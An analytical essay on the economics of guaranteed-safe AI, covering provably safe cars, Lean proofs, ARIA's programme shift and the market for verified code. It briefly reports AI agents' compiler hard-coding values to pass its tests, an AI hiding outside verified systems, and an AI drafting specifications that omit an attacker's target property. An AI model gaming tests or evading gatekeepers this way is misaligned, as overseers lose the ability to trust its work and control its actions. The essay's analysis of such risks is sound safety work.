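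Hatfield-Dodds doubts that useful sound models are feasible outside trivial cases. A model that allows anything to happen is sound but useless, and he calls the claim that developers can do better "risible". He was willing to bet on this even for a mechanical lock, which is much simpler than a virus. The draft terms in the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024) had the sceptic winning at the end of 2026 unless someone had formally verified a lock, proved that nobody could pick it mechanically, and made at least three copies. A verified lock would refute the strongest version of his criticism but leave the cost of the next domain unknown.

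AI could reduce the work involved. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of world models and find counterexamples to draft specifications, while people keep control of the result. Dickson replies that the good evidence so far concerns theorem proving, whereas the hardest work comes earlier. Tegmark (2025) reports in *Provably Safe AI* that AI systems succeeded in 82% of attempts to write verified programs in the language Dafny and 27% in Lean. These figures are impressive for software, but they don't measure how long it takes to model a bioreactor. Ammann has shown how models could be smaller and easier to write, but not that work on one reduces the work needed for another. Testing this second argument will require evidence on reuse across domains.

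### Two ways out of a niche

Even a company with portable tools may not build a general product, because its customers ask for something else. In a 2012 study of how protected niches help sustainable technologies develop, Adrian Smith and Rob Raven described two ways a technology can gain influence beyond its niche. It can "fit and conform", where its makers adapt it until it can compete in an otherwise unchanged market, or "stretch and transform", where the market changes because some of the niche's rules and priorities become normal elsewhere.

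A wind farm that sells electricity at the same price as a coal plant fits and conforms to the existing market. A carbon price transforms the market by making low emissions matter to every power station, when only a few customers used to care about them. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI need to know which of the two they are aiming for. A verified system that conforms has to match unverified rivals on price and range of tasks, while one that transforms its market can remain somewhat more expensive, provided that regulators, insurers or buyers come to require a guarantee from everyone.

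Safety-critical customers probably push suppliers to conform to existing practice. A grid operator wants a controller that runs on its existing equipment, satisfies its current inspector, and behaves the same way for many years. These demands are reasonable, but an engineer who spends a year making a controller compatible with an old control room can't spend that year on better modelling tools, and a supplier with an approved product has a good reason not to change it. This is a prediction from incentives that neither Dickson nor Hatfield-Dodds tests.

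### What a provably safe car proves

Self-driving cars show how such a compromise can enter the guarantee itself. In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* (2024), David Manheim set out to refute the view that proofs are useless in a physical world full of people. He proposed to build a safe car in layers:

| Layer | What the developer shows | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system kernel | No buffer overflows, arithmetic exceptions or deadlocks, and a limit on running time | The hardware works as described |
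| Sensors | A low failure rate, estimated by ordinary engineering methods | Road conditions resemble those behind the estimate |
| Driving rules | A car that follows them doesn't cause a crash | The sensors are correct and other road users behave within limits |
| Gate around the neural network | The network can't make the car break the rules | The car has understood the road layout |

The driving rules come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, a system developed by the company Mobileye. One rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front. It assumes that the car behind may keep accelerating during its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at a rate of at least $b$, while the car in front brakes at a rate of at most $B$. The safe distance is the difference between their stopping distances:

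$$d = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{u^2}{2B}$$

Here $v$ is the speed of the car behind, $a$ its maximum acceleration, and $u$ the speed of the car in front. Suppose both travel at 20 metres per second. The car behind has a response time of one second, a maximum acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and a braking rate of 4, while the car in front brakes at 8. The car behind needs 81.5 metres to stop and the car in front needs 25, so the safe distance is 56.5 metres. The rule doesn't depend on why the other driver brakes. It's a good example of the sound overapproximation Ammann has in mind.

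Now suppose there is oil on the road, and the car behind can brake at only 3 metres per second squared. It needs about 102 metres to stop but has only 81.5, so it hits the car in front. A commenter on the post raised this kind of failure, along with cars that misread the layout of the road or must leave it to get around an obstruction. Manheim replied that engineers already deal with slippery roads and faulty brakes by estimating failure rates. That's true, but the result then combines a proof about driving rules with an estimate about brakes, and the buyer's risk depends on both.

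The dispute over pedestrians was longer. The same critic wrongly complained that the rules didn't mention them. RSS has a rule for places with limited visibility, and gives children near a school as an example. Its formal version also requires the car to be able to stop before it comes within 50 centimetres of a pedestrian. But the proof assumes limits on how pedestrians move, which a child sprinting out between two parked cars may exceed. Manheim had written that cars following the rules would "have" accidents only if their sensors were wrong. After the criticism, he changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump into the road, other illegal behaviour, meteors and lightning.

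I don't think this correction makes the proof worthless, but it now guarantees only that the car won't be to blame for a crash, not that it won't crash. Manheim defends this choice on the grounds that no car can avoid every reckless driver, and that people call human drivers safe by a similar standard. Existing law and insurance also reward this guarantee. RSS's promoters have proposed a "safety seal" that would make cars safer and protect manufacturers from liability they consider unwarranted. A manufacturer with such a seal still has reasons to avoid killing children, but the seal gives it little additional reason to pay for a better model of how children run.

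The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich raised a more fundamental objection. A car's perception system must detect when it cannot identify an object, so that the car can slow down. He considers this problem solved for familiar kinds of objects. To detect new kinds, such as a vehicle released last month, the system needs an internal representation that distinguishes them from familiar ones, and he thinks nobody can guarantee that it has one. "Safety in an open world cannot be proved," he concludes. Manheim accepted this as a general claim but not as an objection to his narrower one, and he took up Dietterich's suggestion to put the assumptions in the title.

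Another commenter worried that if the gate around the neural network allows only provably safe actions, the car may hardly be able to drive, but that a looser gate may invalidate the proof. Manheim thinks that for most of the rules the gate only has to limit speed and distance, which is easy to check. He may be right about motorways, but a simple check depends more on the sensors on a crowded street, where the rules also require the car to judge how much it can't see.

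Ammann generally responds to such problems by proposing to monitor the running system and switch to the backup controller if the data depart from the model. Hatfield-Dodds likes the monitor but says it would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. I think he's wrong about that, because a guarantee that depends on a model is worth more when something checks the model. He is right that a buyer could easily misunderstand the word "guarantee". The monitor can't detect a new kind of vehicle that the car confidently misclassifies as a familiar one.

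Manheim shows that conforming also has an advantage, because traffic law gave him a specification that people had already argued over for decades. He suggests borrowing from law in other domains too. For example, helping someone commit a bioterror attack is illegal for humans, and developers could hold AI to the same standard, with a cautious rule that blocks many harmless requests. Law applies in every domain, so this might eventually make specifications more general. But a verifier needs a definition of "help" beforehand, whereas a judge can decide what counts after hearing the evidence. Manheim calls formalising such rules "obviously difficult".

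Ammann wants to transform the market by making developers responsible for showing that their systems are safe. This would address the fit-and-conform problem well if it happened, but she doesn't explain how selling verified systems to a few industries would bring it about, and those industries' suppliers could do well without it. Dietterich proposes measuring progress by how far developers can shrink their assumptions, which would at least show whether verified systems are becoming less narrow. For example, if a carmaker's tenth verified car has the same exceptions for pedestrians as its first, this measure would show no progress on pedestrians, even if the car had improved in other ways.

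### Verified infrastructure and unverified AI

The niche route could also succeed commercially without changing the most dangerous systems. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't expect explicit software to outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. Customers will keep using learned systems for that work, and someone will still have to deal with their risks.

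He doesn't think a ban on autonomous agents would solve this either. Suppose a company sells only an AI tool that answers questions. A customer can turn it into an agent with a simple loop, by asking for the best next action as robot commands, carrying them out, and asking again. Omohundro replies that a powerful AI could accept only formal problems and return solutions with proofs, and that this would be enough to solve any problem people want solved. The loop would then be much less dangerous, because a gatekeeper would check every action. But Omohundro assumes that people can state all their problems formally, which contradicts the argument about easy domains.

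A successful niche might even reduce the pressure to make other AI systems safe. A minister who hears that "guaranteed-safe AI" runs the national grid may conclude that AI safety is making good progress, although the grid controller has no effect on chatbots. One commenter on Ammann's post thought "guaranteed" was a misnomer for one layer of protection among several. Still, Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds give no example of a verified product making people complacent about unverified ones, and people who see a guarantee on the grid could instead start to ask for one elsewhere. Much may depend on who writes the rules, because an electricity regulator impressed by a verified controller can require one from every grid operator but has no authority over chatbots.

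The best reply is that verified infrastructure can limit the damage from unverified AI. If a DNA synthesis machine makes only permitted sequences, it doesn't matter whether the request came from a biologist, a terrorist or an out-of-control AI. Tegmark and Omohundro would put such barriers at every stage of an attack, including the chips that run the AI and the drones that might spread a virus. Ammann makes a similar argument for software. An AI that finds bugs helps attackers as much as defenders, but software without exploitable bugs would give attackers much less to find. Developers could get these benefits without extending verification to general AI.

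This answers a good part of the objection, since a niche product can make general AI less dangerous without competing with it. But it protects only the infrastructure it covers. A commenter on Dickson's essay imagined an AI that builds its own factories somewhere hidden, and Omohundro agreed that AI hiding outside the verified system was potentially a huge problem. Persuasion is another gap, because no gatekeeper checks a chatbot's argument before a person reads it.

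Dickson adds that when AI is sold over the internet, someone who receives a proof about a chatbot can't tell whether it describes the system that is answering. A utility doesn't have this problem, because it owns its controller and can send an engineer to inspect it. Ammann would use cryptography to tie each proof to a particular system running on tamper-resistant hardware. AI companies would need that hardware in their own data centres, and selling grid controllers does little to put it there. A company that started with secure hardware, as Goldhaber suggests, would be developing something that general AI also needs. The risk of getting stuck in a niche therefore depends a good deal on which niche a company chooses.

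## The case that general AI progress will cut the costs anyway

A third group expects the price of a proof to fall sharply whoever buys verified systems first, because AI companies have their own reasons to train general-purpose models to write proofs. Supporters and critics of the niche route both assume that the price depends on who the customers are. If the third group is right, a firm that spends five years selling island controllers to fund better proof tools may find that an ordinary AI subscription can by then do the same work.

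The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that verifying a program makes sense only if its bugs would probably cost more than the proof, and that for most programs they wouldn't. His example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines that researchers had verified by 2009. The proof took 20 person-years, or about half a person-day per line. At that rate, and at £500 a day, a 10,000-line program would cost £2.5 million to verify. A railway that expected to lose £10 million from bugs in its signalling software would pay this, but a retailer that expected to lose £100,000 would not. The niche route looks for more customers like the railway. Kleppmann expects AI to make verification cheap enough for customers like the retailer, which in this example would take a 25-fold fall in price.

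He also mentions that even engineers who work on medical devices and aircraft rarely use formal methods. This should worry supporters of the niche route, because those industries have wanted reliable software for decades, yet their demand has not made proofs cheap.

### Why AI companies might train provers anyway

A proof checker can grade a model's work without human help. The developer gives the model a theorem, the model writes a candidate proof, and the checker accepts or rejects it. Training then makes the model more likely to write proofs like the accepted ones, and the developer can repeat this millions of times. Hallucinations do little harm, as Kleppmann points out, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again.

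Tests are automatic too, but a model can learn to pass them without solving the problem. Leonardo de Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) gives the example of a C compiler that Anthropic's AI agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. It has 100,000 lines and can compile large, widely used programs, but de Moura says it hard-codes values to satisfy its tests. Hard-coding wouldn't work on a proof checker, because a proof has to cover every input. De Moura is an expert with a stake in the outcome, since he created Lean, the programming language and proof checker that many AI developers now use.

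A proof checker can still have bugs, and training can reward a model for finding them. ARIA's May 2026 call for proposals predicts that AI-driven search will uncover such flaws, and it lists proof checkers among the software worth verifying. Lean's developers try to limit the risk by keeping the kernel, the part that checks proofs, to a few thousand lines. Lean (2026) also lists independent kernels written in several programming languages, so a user can check the same proof with more than one. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, an October interview with Ben Lorica (2026), de Moura said that two of the checkers were themselves verified and that a third would follow soon.

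AI companies already train on mathematics and code, so they need little persuading to use this signal. De Moura names Google DeepMind, ByteDance and Mistral among the developers that build on Lean. They can draw on Mathlib, a shared library of over 200,000 formal theorems. Some 750 contributors built it to formalise mathematics, and grid operators didn't have to pay for it.

A proof certificate is equally good whichever model produced it, so buyers can also use the model that finds proofs most cheaply, even if they distrust its developer. In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark conjectures that as neural networks become more intelligent, people will be able to extract a larger fraction of the networks' knowledge and turn it into provably safe code. If he is right, general AI progress might make world models cheaper as well as proofs, but he doesn't measure that fraction.

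Kleppmann and de Moura expect demand for verification to grow along with supply. According to de Moura, Google and Microsoft both report that AI writes 25–30% of their new code. People can't carefully review code as fast as AI writes it, so Kleppmann would rather have the AI prove that its code is correct. De Moura thinks the view that only safety-critical systems can justify the expense of verification is outdated. In his view, any project with expensive bugs would finish sooner if proofs were cheap, because engineers now spend months on testing and certification. Most of the software industry would then be customers for verification.

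### A proof about a compression library

De Moura's best example concerns zlib, a compression library that countless programs use. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, asked Anthropic's model Claude to convert it from C to Lean. Claude wrote a readable version, which passed the library's existing tests, and then proved theorems about it. The most important one says that decompression recovers the original data. For every compression level $\ell$ and all data $x$ of less than $2^{30}$ bytes, about a gigabyte:

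$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x,\ell)) = x$$

The size limit has no practical meaning. Claude chose it because it made the proof work, and de Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it. He cares more that Claude had no special training in theorem proving and needed little guidance. He concludes that AI capability is no longer the barrier to verified software, and that progress now depends on the feedback, automation and library that the platform gives a model. That is a broad conclusion to draw from zlib alone, which de Moura admits is easier to verify than a database or a distributed system because it has a clear written standard and does one thing at a time.

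The theorem also doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller, or other programs to be able to read it, so a "compressor" that left every file unchanged would satisfy it as long as the decompressor did nothing either. In Morrison's experiment, the old test suite guarded against such a useless solution. If the model had chosen its own theorem and nobody had run the tests, the checker would have accepted the useless program.

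### ARIA stops paying for specialised AI

ARIA has since used public money to back the general-progress view. It had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit that would develop the machine learning for Dalrymple's programme. ARIA (2025) described the goal as a general-purpose workflow for turning frontier AI techniques into safeguarded systems. It offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to write full proposals. The winner would need world-class cybersecurity and, among other safeguards, a board whose sole mission was to ensure that the technology served humanity, evidently because ARIA thought the organisation might build something powerful.

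Shortly before the applications were due, ARIA cancelled the award. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), published on 28 November, Dalrymple says he had told colleagues that he would more likely than not select no team. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple now expected many of the capabilities to "come online soon by default". Each of the last four or five frontier models had been better than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations. METR measured software research and development, so he was extrapolating from general ability to the particular skills his programme needed.

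ARIA moved the money into the programme's open-source toolkit, which it evidently did not expect to be built by default. Ammann's 2026 thesis describes the most ambitious version, a common foundation for models of uncertain systems, comparable to the 1970 relational model that modern databases are built on. Its main users would be AI agents. Thousands of them could work in parallel on copies of the same model, and the database would store a theorem only if its proof checked. Dalrymple also hoped AI companies would use the toolkit for training, for example by having models verify a firewall. Their next models would then use the tools better, making the tools more valuable.

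The cancellation fits de Moura's view that the platform is now the bottleneck but doesn't confirm it, because ARIA was acting on a forecast. It never funded a specialised team whose results anyone could compare with those of general models. ARIA had £59 million for the whole programme, and it had good reason not to spend nearly a third of that on something much richer companies might soon produce anyway.

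### From power grids to cybersecurity

ARIA then dropped its planned second call for work on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes such as a power grid. Teams from the first phase could finish their projects, and a few might get extensions. These projects were originally meant to show companies a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service. According to ARIA, rapid progress had "falsified" the hypothesis that high-risk AI might stay out of open release. A gatekeeper can restrain an AI model only if people have to go through the gatekeeper to use it, and someone who can download an equally capable model can run that one without a gatekeeper.

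Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Ammann became director. Her May 2026 thesis drops the hope of early international consensus on gatekeepers and aims instead for societal resilience, which means making the systems society relies on harder to break. It starts with cybersecurity. Dalrymple had already suggested a verified firewall in November, because power grids and air traffic control now use the open internet for connections that once ran on dedicated wires. He also expected software to give faster feedback than physical systems.

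On 20 May, ARIA opened a £20 million call for three to six "blue teams" to build verified security software and one independent "red team" to attack it. In each eight-week cycle, a blue team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, the red team attacks it for one, and both sides' findings determine the next target. One suggested target is the part of a server that handles remote logins over SSH, where a single bug can expose millions of machines. The red team matters because software can be correctly proven to meet its specification and still be open to an attack that the specification omits.

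ARIA has since announced eight projects worth £22 million, an average of £2.75 million each. They range from software for containing AI agents to protection for the code on millions of Android devices. In September ARIA reopened the call on a rolling basis, with a first cut-off on 31 October 2026 and decisions due by 30 November. It expects to fund only a few more projects and may reject every applicant in a round.

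### What remains of the niche-first plan

ARIA still accepts an important part of the argument for starting with safety-critical customers, because it wants early deployments to show that the approach works. In its May call, it warns applicants that technical success is not enough and that someone must adopt the software. Teams own what they build, but if they haven't taken steps to sell or deploy it within a year of finishing, ARIA may transfer the commercial rights or make them release the code. In any case, they must publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders can inspect the claims and the next team can learn from them even if the product is commercial.

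These deployments no longer have to fund better provers, because ARIA expects AI companies to supply those. They show which tools work and whether operators will use them. A verified login server could do this even if it earned almost nothing, whereas in the original niche argument, a developer whose product had no revenue could not continue.

ARIA has given up two larger parts of its original plan. It no longer intends to develop specialised AI for producing safeguarded systems, and it no longer relies on successful demonstrations to bring about an early international agreement. The first decision follows from the general-progress view, but the second does not, because models could become excellent provers while governments still failed to agree. Ammann's pessimism about consensus is a separate political judgement, and someone could reject it while accepting all of Kleppmann's predictions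 about proofs.

### Resilience as a goal in itself

If the goal is resilience, verified systems are worth having even if they never compete with general-purpose AI. A verified login server only has to do what the old one did, at a tolerable speed and price, without letting attackers in. Unlike restraint in Dalrymple's game between two AI developers, adopting such a server benefits an organisation even if nobody else follows.

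Ammann's case for using proofs here, in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, starts from the weakness of patching. She supports using AI to find and fix bugs, but notes that defenders need time to install each fix without interrupting a hospital or a power station. Suppose a system has 100 exploitable bugs, and defenders have a 99% chance of fixing each one before an attacker uses it. If the chances are independent, the probability that they fix all 100 in time is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. A proof can rule out all bugs of a certain kind at once, including those that nobody has found.

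ARIA's call makes the stronger claim that "pure cyber" conflict fundamentally favours the defender. In such a conflict, the attacker can only send data to a machine, and has to find an input that makes the software do something its designers didn't intend. If the designers have specified every permitted behaviour and proved that the software stays within it, no such input exists. The claim doesn't cover attackers who trick an employee, exploit a careless configuration, tamper with a supplier's product, or read secrets from a chip's power consumption. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, and that a robust solution would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide. On that estimate, even a perfect solution would leave 60–70% of the cost in place, and criminals who can no longer break into the software may put more effort into deceiving its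 users.

Ammann compares the task with the effort to fix the millennium bug, when thousands of teams repaired old software before the year 2000. The comparison is encouraging about scale but understates the difficulty. Those teams knew when the fault would occur, had a fairly clear idea of what it looked like, and didn't face an adversary who adapted to their repairs.

Resilience is also easier to explain to a government than a treaty on gatekeepers. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that in October 2026 Britain announced £120 million more for its AI Security Institute and £100 million for a biosecurity laboratory. The government justified the spending by saying that infrastructure and public services need to be resilient. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites because AI models had found critical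 flaws in the programming language PHP. But Britain's plans include AI tools that look for vulnerabilities, which is the approach Ammann wants to move beyond. A minister who cares about resilience may well prefer finding many bugs this year to funding a proof that won't be ready until next year.

This aim offers less than Dalrymple's original one to someone who mainly fears that AI will escape human control, because hardened software doesn't limit who can build such an AI.

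### What AI companies may leave undone

AI models get good at proofs by training on feedback from a program that checks them, but no program can check whether a specification matches what people meant. Engineers can at least check a model of a battery against measurements, but AI companies have little reason to collect such measurements on an island.

The savings from cheaper proofs depend on how much of the total cost goes to proofs. If proofs make up 90% of the cost of a verified program and become free, the program costs a tenth as much. If they make up 25% of the cost of a grid controller, its cost falls by only a quarter, because the rest goes to models, specifications and audits.

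Kleppmann concedes that the challenge will move to the specification. He considers this progress because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. He also expects AI to help translate between ordinary and formal language. As a shortcut, De Moura suggests that a programmer write a slow program that is obviously correct, and that AI write a fast one and prove that the two always give the same result. This suits compression well, but nobody can write a short, obviously correct program that reproduces an island's weather.

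Even for processors, according to ARIA's call, the documents that define how they should work often run to hundreds of pages of prose, with ambiguities that engineers notice only when two chips behave differently. Someone has to write a formal description of such a system before an AI model can prove anything about it. Galois, the verification company that published *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, plans to measure which domains improve through larger AI models alone and which need new supporting tools. Those results would do more to settle the dispute than another proof in a domain that already has a clear standard.

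It also matters who writes the specification. De Moura argues that a formal specification protects a buyer even from an AI corrupted by an attacker, because it defines correctness independently of that AI. This is true if people wrote the specification, or at least understood it. If the same AI drafts both the specification and the proof, it can leave out the property the attacker wants to violate, and the proof will still pass the checker. Ammann therefore counts the alignment of frontier models among her open questions. She says how much AI can help still depends on how reliable it is, and asks whether it is safe to assume that models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

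Developers may not buy proofs just because they are cheap. Kleppmann points out that users often bear the cost of bugs while developers don't. A developer who loses nothing when customers' data leaks may skip even an inexpensive proof. He expects culture to become the limiting factor soon, but a change of culture may not be enough if developers don't bear the cost of their mistakes. A grid operator who would be blamed for a blackout has a stronger reason to buy, so safety-critical customers could still be the first buyers even if proofs become cheap.

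### Better provers and better unverified systems

Training that makes an AI better at writing proofs also makes it better at programming, so the unverified alternative improves too. Suppose an unverified program costs £100,000 and a verified one £1 million, and AI makes both ten times cheaper. The verified program still costs ten times as much, but the difference has fallen from £900,000 to £90,000. A company that expects the guarantee to save it £200,000 would now buy the verified program, which it would not have done before. Kleppmann's prediction can therefore come true for ordinary software even if verified software never gets cheaper relative to unverified software.

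The same reasoning works less well for AI systems that act in the world. A company choosing an AI assistant may care little about a £90,000 difference if the unverified assistant can also negotiate with suppliers and the verified one can't. The verified assistant would need a formal specification of negotiation, and cheaper proofs don't provide one. If general models take on new tasks faster than people can formally specify them, verified systems could become cheaper every year and still cover a shrinking share of what AI does.

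Timing is a problem even where specifications exist. When de Moura wrote about Anthropic's compiler in February 2026, AI could write all 100,000 lines but could not yet prove them correct. If proving always lags a year or two behind writing, the newest software will be the least verified, and attackers will be able to search it for flaws with the newest models. ARIA is investing in tools partly to shorten that lag. A hospital that waits for general progress to make proofs cheap has to run unverified software in the meantime, while the same progress makes that software easier to attack.

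## What safety-critical customers pay for

Cheaper proofs help a supplier only if somebody will pay more for the guarantee than it costs to produce. A sensible buyer will pay at most the expected loss that the guarantee removes plus the value of anything that was too risky to do without it. Both amounts depend on what the buyer would use otherwise, which is often an unverified general model with tests, human review and insurance to make up for the missing proof.

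### A ceiling on the price

Suppose the island utility runs its grid with a general model instead of a verified controller. It tests the model heavily, pays an engineer to approve unusual actions, and goes back to the old rules from midnight to five, while the engineer sleeps. The verified controller can run all night. The figures here are invented for illustration.

A blackout costs the utility £4 million, and insurers charge 25% more than the expected loss. The general model adds a 1% chance of a blackout each year, so the extra premium is £50,000. The verified controller adds 0.1%, because its assumptions can fail (the battery gauge may be wrong, for instance), and its extra premium is £5,000. The middle column describes a better general model a few years later, with half the risk and half the need for review:

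| £ thousand per year | General model today | Better general model | Verified controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel saved compared with the old rules | 170 | 170 | 200 |
| Extra insurance | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| Testing and review | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| Benefit before paying for the system | 60 | 115 | 180 |

If the general model's subscription cost is negligible, the utility should pay at most £120,000 a year for the verified controller, the difference between £180,000 and £60,000. Of this, £45,000 comes from lower premiums, £45,000 from reduced testing and review, and £30,000 from running overnight. The total over ten years, ignoring interest, is £1.2 million. In the earlier example, ten island controllers cost £0.92 million each to supply, so the company can sell them at a profit.

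The utility was never going to install a general model that nobody tests or reviews, but a seller would rather compare its product with one. If such a model added a 5% chance of a blackout, the premium would be £250,000, and the guarantee would seem worth £245,000 in insurance alone.

The ceiling also depends on who bears the loss. If households and shops suffer three-quarters of the cost of a blackout and can't claim it back, the utility insures only the remaining quarter. The ceiling drops to about £86,000 a year, or £0.86 million over ten years, and the company loses money on its first ten islands. If a regulator instead forbids unverified AI on the grid, the utility's only alternative is the old rulebook, and the ceiling rises to £180,000 a year. Either the liability rule or the ban could affect sales more than a better proof would.

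The better general model lowers the ceiling to £65,000 a year, although the verified controller performs as well as before. Over ten years that comes to £650,000, which doesn't cover even the £0.8 million of local work for each additional island. A supplier can therefore lose a healthy market because general models improve, even if it makes no mistakes.

### Who buys verified code

The clearest demand comes from organisations that want a proof about a program or a circuit. Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company, employs specialists in automated reasoning, the use of logic to prove properties of systems. Its customers write access policies that determine who may read which files. Amazon's tool Zelkova translates a policy into a logical formula, and a solver works out whether any outsider could get in. The Amazon scientist Neha Rungta said in a 2022 lecture that there were a billion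 solver queries a day. Amazon includes the basic check in its service and charges a small fee for some checks against a customer's own rules, so most customers pay for these proofs through the price of the service.

Since 2025 Amazon has also sold a similar check for chatbots. A company supplies its rules, such as those on parental leave, and a language model translates both the rules and the chatbot's answers into logic. A solver then tests whether the answers are consistent with the rules. This is closer to guaranteed-safe AI because it checks what an AI system does, but the language model can mistranslate the rules or the answers. Amazon advertises accuracy of up to 99%, which is good for a chatbot but falls short of the certainty expected of a mathematical proof.

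Chipmakers have paid for verification for decades because they can rarely repair a circuit after they have sold it. Intel took a charge of $475 million after customers discovered in 1994 that its Pentium processor divided some numbers incorrectly. By 2009, its engineers relied mainly on formal verification to check the part of the Core i7 processor that does arithmetic, replacing much of the usual testing. Chipmakers also license verification software from suppliers such as Cadence and Synopsys, so outside companies in this industry can earn recurring revenue from proofs.

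Blockchain firms have a similar reason to pay. A smart contract is a short program that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules, and its developers often can't change it once it is running. In 2016 a thief used a flaw in a smart contract called The DAO to take about $60 million. Developers now hire firms such as Certora and Runtime Verification to prove that their contracts can't pay out more than they should. Because the contracts are small and the possible losses are enormous, the price ceiling is about as favourable here as it can be.

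Aerospace manufacturers pay for proofs partly to reduce testing. A supplement to the international standard for aircraft software lets them submit proofs in place of some tests, and Airbus replaced some low-level tests with proofs for the A380. But formal methods remain rare in the industry, as Kleppmann observed. A manufacturer that has already built a test laboratory and trained its staff to satisfy inspectors saves less by using proofs than one starting from scratch.

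Defence agencies pay for research as well as products, and the two are easy to confuse. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained red-team attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This is good evidence that verified software works, but weaker evidence of demand. DARPA paid to find out whether the method was possible, whereas an air force buying helicopters has to weigh the method against everything else in its budget.

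Intel and Amazon do much of their formal verification with their own staff. They clearly find proofs worth the money, but in-house work has no sale price that a start-up could use to set its own. These buyers' specifications can all be written without modelling anything as complex as the weather. For example, a specification can state the correct result of a division or whether outsiders may open a file.

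### Revenue, grants and investment

Verification start-ups have raised far more from investors than they are reported to have earned from customers. Axiom, which trains AI to write proofs in Lean, raised $200 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.6 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026). Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reported that Axiom's rival Harmonic was valued at $1.45 billion in a $120 million round, which the chipmaker Nvidia joined in January. Another start-up, &Truth, raised $70 million in its seed round.

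Smaller companies have raised money for narrower products. Theorem raised $6 million to build tools that check AI-written software, according to VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI-written bugs before they ship*. Pramaana Labs raised $27 million for a system that withholds an AI model's answer unless it can prove the answer correct under the field's rules. The five rounds total $423 million.

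Investors are putting in this money because of what they expect customers to buy later. Sacra, an investment research firm, says in *Axiom as quant verification infrastructure* that Axiom's valuation has risen rapidly "despite generating no revenue". Sacra thinks investors are betting on hedge funds and other quantitative traders, for whom one hidden error in a pricing model could cost far more than the software. This version of the price-ceiling argument may be correct, but a hedge fund already has people who check pricing models, limits on how much a trader can lose, and the option of trading a small sum first, so a proof is worth only the protection it adds to these.

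If a mature software company is worth ten times its annual sales, Axiom needs sales of $160 million a year to justify its present valuation. That could come from 1,600 customers paying $100,000 each, though one large contract with a chipmaker could replace hundreds of them. The multiple and the price are illustrative, and investors may hope for much more.

A valid proof can leave out something the buyer cares about, as the theorem about zlib did. But Menlo Ventures, which led Axiom's funding round, says Axiom's verified AI "cannot hallucinate, and it can prove its outputs are safe." A buyer who believes this may overpay at first and then refuse to renew, which would be worse for the niche route than slow early sales.

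Axios reported in May that peer-reviewed journals had accepted some of Axiom's proofs, with formal certificates accompanying conventional papers. Mathematicians care about this technical achievement, but few of them can spend as much as a hedge fund. Axiom may need to earn its money from checking AI-written code, which SiliconANGLE describes as its main ambition. Buyers in that market can also turn to the general coding models that write the code.

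### What happened to ARIA's application teams

ARIA made the most direct attempt to find buyers for AI verified against a model of the physical world. In the August 2024 call for applications, Dalrymple offered about ten teams a total of £5.4 million for pilots of 12 to 15 months. He wrote that verified software suited the method very well because the specification can do the job of a separate world model, but that the AI community already considered it possible and valuable. He excluded it because ARIA exists to change people's minds about what is possible, and chose physical systems, whose market was less certain.

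The call invited customers as well as product developers, and ARIA was willing to fund both. A customer such as a grid operator or a hospital would explain its needs, describe how well its present methods worked, and help plan a deployment. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for applicants, adds that ARIA would cover all of a team's costs where necessary, without requiring matched funding.

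These terms were sensible for early research, but they provide little evidence of demand. An operator that joined a pilot was curious enough to commit staff time, which ARIA may have paid for. Operators' willingness to pay a tenth of the cost of an average pilot, or £54,000, would have been better evidence than letters of support.

In the first phase, teams had to write models and specifications by hand or find existing ones, but they were not expected to finish a working product. Dalrymple would judge product developers partly on whether they had found "a credible deployment path". He planned a second phase in which two to four full-time teams would build a proof of concept and then something an operator could deploy. The call gives the budget as both £8.4 million and £8.2 million, so each team could expect roughly £2 million to £4 million. The most ambitious target was for an operator to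 be using a safeguarded system in its daily work by 2028.

Three of the projects give an idea of the range:

| Project | Sector | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| SAILS, led by the start-up HASH | Pharmaceuticals | Cheaper and more reliable supply chains for medicines |
| SAGEflex, at the University of Oxford | Electricity | Coordination of many small users and producers |
| Net AI's project | Telecommunications | Lower energy use in mobile networks |

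ARIA describes the results of SAILS in most detail. Besides its interviews, the team built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the applications that seemed most promising. It is now working with industrial partners to build and test products. This is respectable progress for a team that started from scratch, but ARIA doesn't name the partners or say whether they are paying, which a sceptic would want to know.

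PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* explains why the SAGEflex team expects demand, citing an estimate from an International Energy Agency initiative that flexible electricity use could save $270 billion on strengthening networks worldwide by 2040. Spread over fifteen years, that would be $18 billion a year. But the saving comes from flexibility, and the value of a guarantee is only the part that operators couldn't get without one. If people charge their cars at night in response to simple price signals, much of the $18 billion will be saved without a learned controller.

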